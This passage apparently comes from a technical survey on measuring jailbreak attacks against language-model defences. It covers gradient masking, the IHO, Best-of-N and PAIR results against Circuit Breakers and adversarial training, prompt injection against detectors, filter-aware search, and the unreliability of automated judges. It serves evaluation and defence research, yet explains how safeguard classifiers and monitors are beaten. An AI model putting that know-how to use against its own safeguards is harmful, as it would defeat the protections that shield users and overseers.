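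When gradients are masked, the attack follows misleading slopes and tries the wrong token swaps. The rounding problem in defensive distillation doesn't affect GCG, because GCG tries to raise the probability of an unlikely opening. When that probability is near zero, the slope is near −1 (−0.97 in the earlier example). But slopes further back in the network can still shrink toward zero or point the attack in the wrong direction, and a filter in front of the model may have no slope at all.

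A gradient attack with a weak search can stop before it finds prompts that would work, even though its loss would score them well. This is a bigger risk with text than with images because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change gradually. Doubling the number of steps alone raised GCG++'s success rate on Llama-2-7B by 14 percentage points.

If a gradient attack's loss doesn't track how harmful the replies are, the search can find prompts with a low loss that still get harmless replies, or it can discard prompts with a high loss that would have produced harmful ones.

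An evaluator can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a gradient attack stops at a loss of 4.0 and the model still refuses. The following results are invented:

| Further test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss and number of evaluations, but random candidates in place of the gradient's | Loss falls to 1.0 and the reply is harmful | Masked gradients |
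| Same attack with ten times as many steps and several restarts | Loss falls to 1.0 and the reply is harmful | Weak search |
| Compute the loss of a prompt that a text-only attack has found to work | Loss is 9.0, although the reply is harmful | Loss doesn't track harm |

In the last row, the model gives the target opening a probability of about 0.0001 but complies using different words. A search that minimizes this loss would prefer the prompt it already has, which fails. If the working prompt had a loss of 1.0 instead, the loss would have ranked it above the failing prompt, and the problem would be in the gradients or the search. However, GCG only tries short suffixes, so it could never have reached a working prompt that rewrites the whole request. In that case, the evaluator should let the search change more of the prompt before considering other causes.

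The explanations can also apply together. A defence might both mask the gradients and make the opening of a reply a poor guide to the rest. Fixing only one of these problems would then not be enough to make the attack work.

### Three defended models

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch et al., 2026) gives an example of the gap between resisting gradient attacks and resisting text-only ones. Its attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains an attacker model using only the target's replies. The attacker writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its harmful content is. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the highest-scoring ones and less likely to write prompts like the lowest-scoring ones.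 The improved attacker writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

The attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. It works without written instructions on how to attack, so it has no built-in bias toward role play or any other approach.

The team tested IHO on three defences that change the model itself:

- Circuit Breakers trains the model to redirect the internal activations that go with harmful content. When the defence works, a harmful answer breaks down into empty or incoherent text.
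- Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations during training in ways that make a harmful answer more likely, and teaches the model to refuse anyway.
- Continuous adversarial training applies the same idea to the embeddings of the input tokens. The disturbances don't have to match any real token, which makes them much cheaper to compute than a GCG suffix.

The comparison used the same 60 harmful requests that IHO trained on. Each attack got 512 replies per request, and a request counted as broken if any reply scored above 0.8. Limbach's team also ran an untrained version of the same attacker.

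| Target | GCG | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Untrained attacker | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added defence | 85% | 50% | 92% | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no added defence | 68% | 45% | 85% | 57% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, no added defence | 53% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 0% | 42% | 12% | 57% |

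On the three defended models, GCG succeeded on 0, 6 and 1 of the 60 requests, while IHO succeeded on 37, 33 and 34. A human check of some of the replies lowered these figures, particularly for Circuit Breakers, but IHO still succeeded more often than GCG.

The results were closer on the undefended models. GCG, which uses gradients, came within 2 points of IHO on Qwen2.5-7B but trailed it by 20 on the larger Qwen model. On Llama-3-8B, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, beat GCG by 20 points and matched IHO.

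Best-of-N also uses no gradients, yet it did about as badly as GCG on the defended models, so seeing only text is not an advantage in itself. IHO's success there came largely from training on the target's judged replies, which raised its rate from 32% to 62% on Circuit Breakers and by even more on the other two. But even the untrained attacker did better on Circuit Breakers than GCG, which broke none of the requests. Both attacks used short prompts, so the difference probably lies in what the prompts contained.

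The trained attacker also worked on 40 requests it hadn't seen, breaking 72%, 45% and 53% of them on the three defended models. When a classifier checked the Circuit Breakers model's prompts and replies, IHO still broke 35% of the original 60 requests. There is no GCG result for that setup because the classifier replaces harmful replies with a fixed refusal, which leaves GCG no gradient to follow.

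### How fair was the comparison?

The team ran the gradient attack, GCG, for the usual 500 steps with default settings and did not adapt it to any of the three defences. They sampled 50 replies at each step but counted only the final 512, which come from roughly the last ten steps. Zou and Nurlanov's groups found that prompts from the end of a search are not always the most effective, so GCG might have scored somewhat higher if the team had counted replies from the whole run.

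The attacks had equal numbers of judged replies at the end but not equal resources. IHO's 512 replies exclude its training, which is listed as 15,360 samples per cycle for up to six cycles, or about 1,500 extra replies per request. GCG also used far more computation than the 512 replies suggest, because it evaluated many candidates at every step. It is also unclear which model received the continuous training. The paper's text gives Llama-3, but its list of model sources gives a version of Llama-2-7B, so the undefended Llama-3 row may be the wrong baseline for that defence.

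There are some clues about why GCG failed, but the cause is harder to establish because the comparison doesn't include a gradient-free search on the same loss, which would have been the most direct test for gradient masking.

GCG's loss may well explain why the model trained with latent adversarial training resists it. When Limbach and colleagues lowered the judge's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, GCG's success rate rose from 10% to 48%. The attack was therefore getting replies with some harmful content on many requests, but its loss covers only the opening of a reply, so it wasn't optimizing for more detailed ones. Judge errors alone probably don't explain the increase, because Best-of-N stayed at 0% on this model under the lower threshold.

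The lower threshold hardly helped on the other two defences, where GCG reached only 7% and 5%. For Circuit Breakers, Derya and Sunar cite Schwinn and Geisler, who attacked the embeddings directly and succeeded 100% of the time after making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. Ordinary users can't do this because a service accepts only text. But the result shows that gradients could guide an attack on these models when the attacker didn't have to choose real tokens. This suggests that GCG failed because its search was weak, though the changes may also have improved the loss.

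Circuit Breakers could also make a high probability of the target opening a weaker sign of harmful output than it is on an ordinary model, because the model may begin to comply and then produce nonsense.

Adversarial training might cause masking too. Brendel and colleagues noted that robust training of image classifiers often creates a flat region around each training image, where neither gradients nor small trial changes show an attacker which way to move. If latent or continuous training does something similar around ordinary harmful requests, a search that changes one token at a time would make little progress, while an attacker model that writes an entirely different prompt might land outside the flat region. The experiments by Limbach and colleagues don't test this hypothesis.

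Training an attacker on a judge's scores can also reward the wrong behavior. When the team trained PAIR's attacker model the same way against Circuit Breakers, the average harmfulness score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but the share of requests that got a reply scoring above 0.8 fell. They suspect the attacker learned to ask milder questions, which more often produced slightly harmful answers.

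### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues also tested 12 defences with attacks tuned to each one. They used four families of attack: a gradient-based method, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested changes to the most successful prompts so far, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They didn't run every family on every defence, but chose whichever seemed most likely to work.

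They recommend the three families of attacks that work directly on text, because searching over separate tokens is difficult and small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour. They also point out that simple gradient-based programs broke image defences far better than people could, but skilled people still routinely outperform automated attacks on language models.

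Only two of the 12 defences faced jailbreaks in the study's main results:

| Jailbreak defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimized against known attacks | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model as described above | 100% with reinforcement learning |

The RPO result shows that properly tuned gradient-based attacks can work well on a defended language model. RPO's 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers is much higher than IHO's 62%, but the two studies used different requests, judges and budgets, so they don't show which attack is stronger. Both results indicate that GCG's near-zero success rate is a poor measure of the model's safety.

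The other ten defences faced prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in what the model reads. The instruction may look harmless, such as a request to delete a file, so an attack can succeed without overcoming any refusal. These results are therefore weak evidence about refusals, although they show the same weakness in how researchers test defences.

A fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two prompt-injection defences that mark or repeat the user's instructions. The genetic algorithm raised this to over 95% for both. Against a model that Meta researchers had trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. The successful attacks that the study reports from the human competition were also prompt injections, including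 265 against one defence and 178 against another.

Some attacks that work on text also use scores from the system they target. Against the detectors, the genetic algorithm received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision. The results show that an attacker can succeed without gradients, but not that one would do equally well without scores.

An attacker can gain more from knowing how a defence works than from having its weights. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model tries to take the same actions both times, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. The genetic algorithm succeeded 76% of the time without a description of this defence and 95% of the time with one.

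### Defences that depend on staying hidden

Some defences look strong because the attacker doesn't know they are there. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that blocks improbable text, which should catch the gibberish that GCG produces, and three defences that add safety text to the prompt. They gave the attacker full access to the defended system. Under attack, two Llama models and Vicuna-7B refused between 0% and 2% of 50 AdvBench requests, as few as with no defence. The researchers counted refusals by checking for refusal phrases, so some of the other replies may have been harmless.

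The team then removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used Llama-3-8B with the filter, 100 search steps and three random starting seeds:

| Version of the attack | Average success | Results for the three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 90%, 88%, 86% |
| Ignores the filter during the search | 8.0% | 2%, 0%, 22% |
| Allows the tokens to change between search and use | 9.3% | 16%, 4%, 8% |
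| Starts afresh for each request | 36.0% | 46%, 32%, 30% |
| Uses gradients to choose candidates | 42.7% | 42%, 82%, 4% |

An attacker who optimized against the model alone and then sent the result through the filter would have succeeded 8% of the time and might have concluded that the defence was strong. Including the filter in the search raised the success rate to 88%, and running the search for up to 500 steps raised it to 99.3%.

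The technical fault in the third row is easy to overlook. GCG searches over tokens, but the finished prompt is passed to the model as text, which the software splits into tokens again. If the new tokens differ from the original ones, the model receives a prompt that GCG never tested. If the attack then fails, a developer could mistake the failure for robustness.

The complete attack uses no gradients, and adding them back halved its success rate. This comparison is the test for masked gradients described earlier, using the same loss and number of candidates. The result suggests that gradients were misleading in this defended system, perhaps because they favoured improbable tokens that the filter then blocked. The evidence is only suggestive, because with gradients one of the three seeds reached 82% and another only 4%. On an undefended Llama-2, Nurlanov and colleagues had found hardly any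 difference between searching with and without gradients.

Full access helped here mainly because the attacker could include the whole system in the search and reproduce its tokens exactly. An attacker without the weights could probably run much the same attack if they received scores from the complete system and knew how it divided text into tokens.

Derya and Sunar found a similar drop with JBShield, a defence that reads the model's internal activations and flags a prompt when it detects both a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal. JBShield's designers had already tested it with an adaptive attack, a version of GCG aimed at those signals, and reported a success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar adapted the attack more effectively by changing the loss so that the search weakened the model's internal tendency to refuse while keeping the toxic signal below its threshold. The jailbreak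 signal stayed on, but that signal alone doesn't trigger the defence. This attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% at best.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a defence and reported that their best attack on it, designed with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much compute. Other researchers may find a better loss for attacking that defence as well.

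### Defences that add randomness

Chen and colleagues had much less success against three defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the prompt. Under the same full-access attack, these systems still refused 62% to 88% of requests. The team doesn't believe the defences are that robust. An attacker who can add 20 tokens should be able to change how a safety detector classifies a request. Random changes make a working suffix harder to find, but one should still exist.

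This resembles the random defences for image classifiers, which Athalye and colleagues broke by averaging gradients over several random versions of the picture. Averaging would in principle work for a token search too, but testing ten random versions of every candidate would take ten times as many queries. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra queries could still matter to someone attacking a paid service with a query limit.

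Because a failed attack can't establish that a defence is safe, Chen and colleagues also calculated guarantees for detectors that see randomly altered copies of a prompt. These guarantees limit the worst result any attacker could cause by changing a given number of tokens. With a detector based on Llama-3-8B and changes limited to a suffix, the decision was provably safe against an average of 6.41 replaced tokens. For one based on GPT-4o, with changes allowed anywhere in the prompt, the average was 2.02. A 20-token suffix is well beyond either guarantee, so a detector's true robustness to one remains unknown even if the attacks tried so far have failed. The guarantees also don't cover whether the chat model behind the detector would refuse.

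### What an evaluator can claim

If a gradient attack fails and a text-only attack succeeds, someone with no special access can break the model, at a rate that depends on the judge and the budget. The gradient result is then no evidence of safety. Showing that the gradients are masked would take a further test, since a weak search would produce the same pattern. Retraining the model to have more useful gradients would not stop the text-only attack.

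If simple or uninformed attacks fail and an adapted attack with full access succeeds, the weakness is real, but the result doesn't show that an ordinary user could exploit it. The defence may still stop people who don't know how it works, which is why Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attackers. A claim that the defence stops such people should name the attackers tested and what they knew. The claim doesn't cover anyone who has the weights and the defence, and it may stop being true if the design leaks or an attacker works it out from the system's replies.

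If every attack fails, the evaluator can report which attacks failed, how long they ran and how well they were adapted. Only a guarantee like the one Chen and colleagues calculated can rule out untried attacks, and only for the kinds of changes it covers.

Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds on it, instead of reporting a separate average for each attack. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 30 out of 100 requests and a text-only attack breaks 25, with 10 broken by both. The model is vulnerable on at least 45 requests, which neither attack's success rate would show.

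## How is attack success counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

When a request counts as broken if any attack on it succeeds, the judge's mistakes can inflate the total, because one harmless reply misjudged as harmful is enough to count the request as broken. The size of this effect depends on how often the judge is wrong and how many replies it grades.

### Four ways to judge a reply

The simplest automatic method is refusal-phrase matching, in which a program searches the reply for stock phrases, such as an apology, and counts a success if it finds none. This takes almost no computing power, but it counts nonsense, a change of subject or an unusually worded refusal as a success, and a harmful answer that opens with an apology as a failure. Tan and colleagues found a gap of about 30 points on AdvBench between the success rates from phrase matching and from GPT-4o's judgments, and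 a smaller gap on coding requests. For Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate was 24 points higher on coding requests than on AdvBench when judged by GPT-4o, but only 12 points higher when measured by phrase matching.

A yes-or-no classifier is a model that reads a request and its reply and decides whether the reply is harmful. It can recognize a refusal in any wording, but it may flag a reply for harmful-sounding language rather than harmful content. Limbach and colleagues tried several judges before choosing one for their attack, IHO. One classifier, Aegis, counted empty replies as successes. Two versions of Llama Guard gave high scores to the toxic gibberish that the Circuit Breakers model produces when its defence works.

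StrongREJECT, the judge they chose, gives a graded score instead. A refusal scores zero, and empty or incoherent text should score near zero because it is neither specific nor convincing. To turn these scores into an ASR, researchers have to pick a threshold, which can greatly change the result. On Circuit Breakers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut IHO's success rate from 100% to 62% and Best-of-N's from 55% to 5%. A threshold also ignores how far a score is from it. With a threshold of 0.5, four replies that each score 0.49 count as a failure, but one reply at 0.51 and three at zero count as a success.

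The other methods are usually checked against human judgments, but those depend on how harm is defined. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used a five-point scale and counted replies as harmful at level 3 or higher. At level 3, the model gives some relevant information with significant caveats. The labellers rated the model's willingness to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so malicious code that doesn't run could still count as harmful. Counting only usable instructions would give a lower ASR for the same replies.

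### Standard requests

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, supply requests that different teams can share. HarmBench's test set has 400 harmful requests and comes with a classifier, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, to judge responses. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories. Two results on the same requests aren't comparable if the judges differ, and researchers often combine one project's requests with another's judge. Limbach's team, for example, used JailbreakBench's requests with StrongREJECT's judge.

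Because these collections are public, developers may have trained newer models on them. Xu and colleagues found that several recent models resisted attacks using HarmBench requests much better than older ones. After two further experiments, they concluded that exposure to the dataset couldn't be the only reason for the improvement.

### How often automated judges agree with people

Schwinn's team collected human labels for 6,642 replies to 100 HarmBench requests. The replies came from four open models, which received either the plain requests or one of four attacks: GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, Best-of-N and PAIR. StrongREJECT had scored every one of these replies above 0.5, but people rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the other way round, but it also reports that low harm ratings were the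 most common, which fits 22%.)

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A different threshold would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

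These figures cover only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Judges may do better than a coin flip across everything a model writes, because the sample leaves out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. It also leaves out harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. But the ASR is calculated from the flagged replies, so errors in judging them distort it directly.

Using several judges may not correct their errors, because they tend to make the same ones. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three of the four had misjudged a reply, the fourth's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, which Schwinn and colleagues released as a separate benchmark.

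Xu and colleagues measure a judge's reliability by how close its attack success rate (ASR) is to the ASR found by human judges. Opposite errors can cancel out in this comparison. If a judge labels 100 requests, counts ten failed attacks as successes and misses ten real successes, its ASR is correct even though 20 of its labels are wrong.

### Attacks that exploit the judge's errors

An attack can raise its ASR by drawing out harmless replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful, even if nobody intended it to. Best-of-N does this by sampling many replies, each of which is another chance for a false positive. An attack that uses the judge's scores as feedback does it more directly, because the search keeps any prompt whose reply scores well, including prompts that lead to harmless replies the judge scores too high.

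IHO trains its attacker model on StrongREJECT's scores, so Limbach and colleagues also scored its results with HarmBench's classifier. The table shows success rates for the untrained and trained attackers on 40 requests that they had not used in training:

| Target | StrongREJECT: untrained → trained | HarmBench classifier: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 25% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
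| Circuit Breakers with a detector | 20% → 57% | 30% → 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 23% → 45% | 33% → 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 23% → 53% | 28% → 53% |

On the two models with adversarial training, the trained attacker beats the untrained one by at least 20 points under both judges. On Circuit Breakers, its lead is 47 points under StrongREJECT but 10 under HarmBench's classifier. The trained attacker may have learned to exploit StrongREJECT's errors, or HarmBench's classifier may have overrated the model's replies to the untrained attacker, because Circuit Breakers produces the kind of broken text that misleads classifiers. Judge errors can't explain the whole gain, because the trained attacker kept its lead on Circuit Breakers when a person read the replies.

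### One attempt, or any of many

A success rate per attempt and a success rate within *n* attempts can be very different. Suppose a researcher collects *m* replies for one request and the judge flags *k* of them. The expected chance of at least one success among *n* attempts drawn from this pool is

1 − C(*m* − *k*, *n*) / C(*m*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no success. With 4 successes in 512 attempts, the rate per attempt is 0.8%, but the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts is about 58%.

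A common shortcut estimates the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − *k*/*m*)^*n*, where *k*/*m* is the observed success rate. This gives 54% here. Limbach and colleagues point out that the shortcut is too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

Researchers should apply the formula to each request separately and average the results, because success rates can differ between requests. If the overall rate is 1% per attempt, the ASR within 100 attempts is 63% when every request succeeds 1% of the time, but only 1% when one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. The formula also assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. That holds for Best-of-N or a trained attacker that no longer changes, but not for PAIR or random search, where later prompts depend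 on earlier ones. For those attacks, the number of queries before the first success is more informative.

False alarms also build up as an attack submits more replies, as they did for Best-of-N. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies and the model never gives a harmful answer, an attack that submits 512 replies per request gets a false success on about 92% of requests, compared with 0.5% for an attack that submits one.

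### Correcting for false alarms

A judge's precision is the share of its flagged replies that are actually harmful. Limbach and colleagues estimated it separately for each pairing of attack and model. One author read 100 of the replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, or all of them if there were fewer, and marked each as harmful or harmless. The author didn't know which attack or defence had produced each reply, but no second person checked the labels.

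If the precision is *p* and the judge flags *K* replies to a request, the chance that at least one of them is really harmful is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.5, a request with one flagged reply counts as 0.5 of a success, and a request with four flagged replies counts as 0.94. The corrected ASR is the average of these values over all requests, counting those with no flagged replies as zero.

The study's finding that automated judges can overstate attack success by up to 213% comes from a single case, the untrained attacker on Circuit Breakers. StrongREJECT had flagged only 65 replies, so the author could read all of them. After this check, the ASR fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, or from 22 to 7 of the 60 training requests. The paper's main comparison gives 32% for the same pairing, so these replies probably come from a different run.

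The correction assumes that every flagged reply is equally likely to be harmful, independently of the others. Both assumptions can easily fail. Suppose two requests have four flagged replies each, and all four are harmful for one request and harmless for the other. The precision is 0.5, so the formula counts 0.94 of a success for each request, or 1.88 in total, when the true number is one. Other errors make the corrected ASR too low, because the formula leaves out harmful replies that scored below the threshold, and estimating *p* from a limited sample lowers the result slightly on average. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't claim that the corrected figure is a lower bound.

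Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the precision, to show the effect on a ranking. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest afterwards. This correction assumes only one flagged reply per request, which suits an attack that stops at the first one. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead. At their overall precision of 22%, about 12 flagged replies would give 95% confidence that at least one was harmful, if the errors were independent.

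### Which flaws distort the comparison

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure jailbreaks and finds problems at every stage. Some only add noise, but others favour one kind of attack over another.

Small datasets mostly add noise. Common collections have 100 to 500 requests, and many studies use only 40 to 159 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. A perfect score on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of 93%. Large differences can still be convincing, as Beyer and colleagues accept. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the comparison attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests and the logprob search on 28. The intervals, roughly 89% to 100% and 41% to 70%, don't overlap. But when studies choose different subsets, a gap between two attacks may come from the requests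 rather than the attacks.

Testing only with greedy decoding can make gradient-based and score-based attacks look weaker than they are. Researchers often optimize a prompt with GCG and then judge a single greedy reply, whereas many output-only attacks sample a new reply on every try. Prompt B in the earlier example fails every greedy test but would probably produce the complying token within a few random samples, so it could count as a failure for GCG and a success for an output-only attack.

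Each extra reply from the output-only attack also gives the judge another chance to mistakenly count a success. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to separate attacks that submit one reply from those that submit many, and to account for the judge's false-alarm rate when reporting results for attacks that submit many. This division doesn't exactly match whether the attacker has access to model scores, because some score-based searches also test many replies.

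Technical errors mainly lower the success rates of attacks that depend on exact tokens. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable settings for the prompt format, token filter and numerical precision, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, it was 47%. Attacks that work with ordinary text avoid some of these errors because they don't have to line up their tokens with a target opening.

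Inconsistent judges can favour either attacks or defences. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with StrongREJECT on more than five million replies and found that the attack success rate (ASR) differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. Four of those models were versions of Mistral 7B, so even closely related models can affect a judge differently. They suggest reporting results from more than one judge and reading about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

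### Comparing gradient steps with API calls

Two attacks can appear to need similar amounts of computation, or amounts thousands of times apart, depending on the unit. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for GCG to attack one request, plus 500 backward passes to compute gradients. PAIR makes up to 60 calls to the target model and 60 to its attacker model. If each reply has 500 tokens and each token takes one forward pass, PAIR makes up to 60,000 passes in all.

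Passes aren't equal either. GCG reads a whole prompt in each pass, while a model writing a reply can reuse most of its earlier work and process only the newest token. A rough estimate of the computation is two operations per parameter for every token processed. The last row below assumes that each GCG candidate has 100 tokens, and that each PAIR call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500:

| Unit | GCG | PAIR | Ratio |
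|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried on the target | 256,000 | 60 | about 4,300 to 1 |
| Forward passes | 256,000 | 60,000 | about 4 to 1 |
| Tokens processed | 25.6 million | 180,000 | about 140 to 1 |

If all the models are the same size, the last ratio is also roughly the ratio of computation. GCG's backward passes would barely change it. This estimate excludes the computation needed to judge PAIR's replies.

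The useful unit for measuring an attack's effort depends on the attacker. Someone using a paid service cares about the number of calls, the price and the risk that the provider notices, while someone with the weights mainly needs computing time. Attacks such as PAL, which uses a local proxy model, need both calls to the target and local computing time. A fair comparison should therefore list calls to the target separately from total computation, and include the attacker model, the judge and any training in the total. If training serves many requests, researchers can divide its computation among them, provided they state how many.

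Once the units match, Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing the other. Xu and colleagues provide a common unit by counting all the tokens that the target and any helper models read or write. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Average tokens per request | Average time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search on logprobs, with a template | 444,000 | 668 seconds | 97% |
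| PAIR | 74,000 | 112 seconds | 37% |
| Best-of-N | 29,000 | 127 seconds | 11% |

The score-based attack succeeded far more often, but it used six times as many tokens as PAIR and 15 times as many as Best-of-N. Because the attacks had neither equal budgets nor equal success rates, the table can't show how much of the gap comes from access to scores. In Limbach and colleagues' tests, Best-of-N reached 73% on the same model, with 512 attempts per request and a different judge. Plotting each attack's success rate against tokens used would show whether the output-only attacks catch up when given a larger budget or level off.

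## How are models that expose no scores evaluated?

An evaluator who tests a model through a text-only service sees only what a customer sees, so the result depends on which output-only attacks the evaluator runs, how long they run, and what the provider has placed between the model and the caller. The evaluator should choose the attacks, the budget, and the judge before sending the first query, because choosing them after seeing some results can make almost any model look strong or weak.

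A hypothetical service, Model T, reasons before it answers, hides the reasoning, returns no logprobs and rejects prefilled replies. A safeguard classifier checks every prompt and every reply.

### What the attacker can see and do

On Model T, an attacker can write both the system prompt and the user's messages, start new conversations freely, and ask for several replies to the same prompt. The attacker sees either the finished text or, if the classifier blocks the request, a notice that it was blocked.

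The notice shows an attacker that the service blocked a request, and attackers have beaten deployed safeguard classifiers with no feedback except whether each request was blocked. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most harmful requests of a given kind) against the best-defended systems. An evaluator who assumes the attacker can't use block notices is testing against a weaker attacker than Model T will face.

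The attacker's knowledge also matters, as Nasr and colleagues found when they gave their attack a description of the MELON defence. Model T's provider says publicly that it uses a classifier but not how the classifier works, so the evaluator's attacks may rely only on the fact that a classifier is used. The evaluator allows 400 calls for each harmful request and notes whether the provider could suspend the test account partway through.

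The test requests must be ones the provider intends to refuse, and policies change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the model, unlike Fable 5, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security tools, Claude Opus 5 also allows this but still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. An evaluation that uses requests written a few months earlier might therefore count permitted help as a jailbreak.

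### The model alone or the whole system

The evaluator wants to know what a customer could get out of Model T, so the main test covers the whole system, including the classifier. A second test with the classifier off would show how much the model's own refusals contribute, but only the provider can arrange that.

A classifier can change which attack looks best as well as lowering the success rates. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the paper that introduced the IHO attack, Limbach's team ran the same attacks on Qwen2.5-7B with and without PolyGuard, an open detector. Each attack had 512 attempts at each of 60 requests:

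| Attack | Model alone | Model with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 92% | 38% |
| IHO | 87% | 55% |
| PAIR, extended to 512 attempts | 83% | 22% |
| Untrained attacker | 68% | 33% |
| Best-of-N | 50% | 10% |

Jailbreak-R1 did best against the model alone but lost 54 points when the detector was on. IHO lost 32 points and did best with the detector on, probably because it had trained on replies from the guarded system. An evaluator who chose attacks by testing them on an unguarded model would have picked Jailbreak-R1, even though IHO was stronger against the guarded system.

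In some deployed systems, it is hard to tell which model a test is grading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5 launched in June, another model, Opus 4.8, answered the queries that Fable's safeguards caught. With Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 but blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A test of the whole system counts a harmful reply whichever model wrote it, but such a reply is weak evidence of how well Fable itself refuses, so the evaluator should record which model answered wherever the service reveals this.

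Other safeguards don't affect the reply. Besides real-time classifiers, a risk report from Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty (payment for people who report jailbreaks), threat intelligence and rapid response. A test that sends prompts and grades replies mostly measures the classifiers.

One of the monitoring systems prompts Claude to assess each conversation for harm after Claude has replied. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this system catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against another classifier rather than human judgments, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both systems miss. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces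 many false alarms when harm is rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful and the system wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 78 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for a system that selects conversations for review without blocking them.

### Choosing the attacks and checking them

The evaluator divides the 400 calls among several families of attack that use only the model's outputs: 20 for prompts transferred from open models, 80 for an attacker model that rewrites the request, 100 for a trained attacker model and 200 for Best-of-N. A request counts as broken if any attack breaks it. Two people with jailbreaking experience then spend a day on the requests that no attack broke, and the evaluator reports their results separately.

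If all these attacks fail, Model T may be strong, or the evaluator may have run them badly. The evaluator can't tell which from the replies alone, so they run the same attacks on an open model with an open safeguard classifier, where GCG and random search on logprobs are also possible.

Suppose that, out of 100 requests to the open model, the gradient-based and score-based attacks break 70 and the output-only attacks break 68, with 58 broken by both. In total, 80 requests are known to be breakable, and the output-only attacks broke 85% of them. The 12 they missed are worth examining because they may reveal a kind of attack that the output-only set lacks. If the output-only attacks had broken only 20 of the 80, a low success rate on Model T would be very weak evidence that its refusals hold up.

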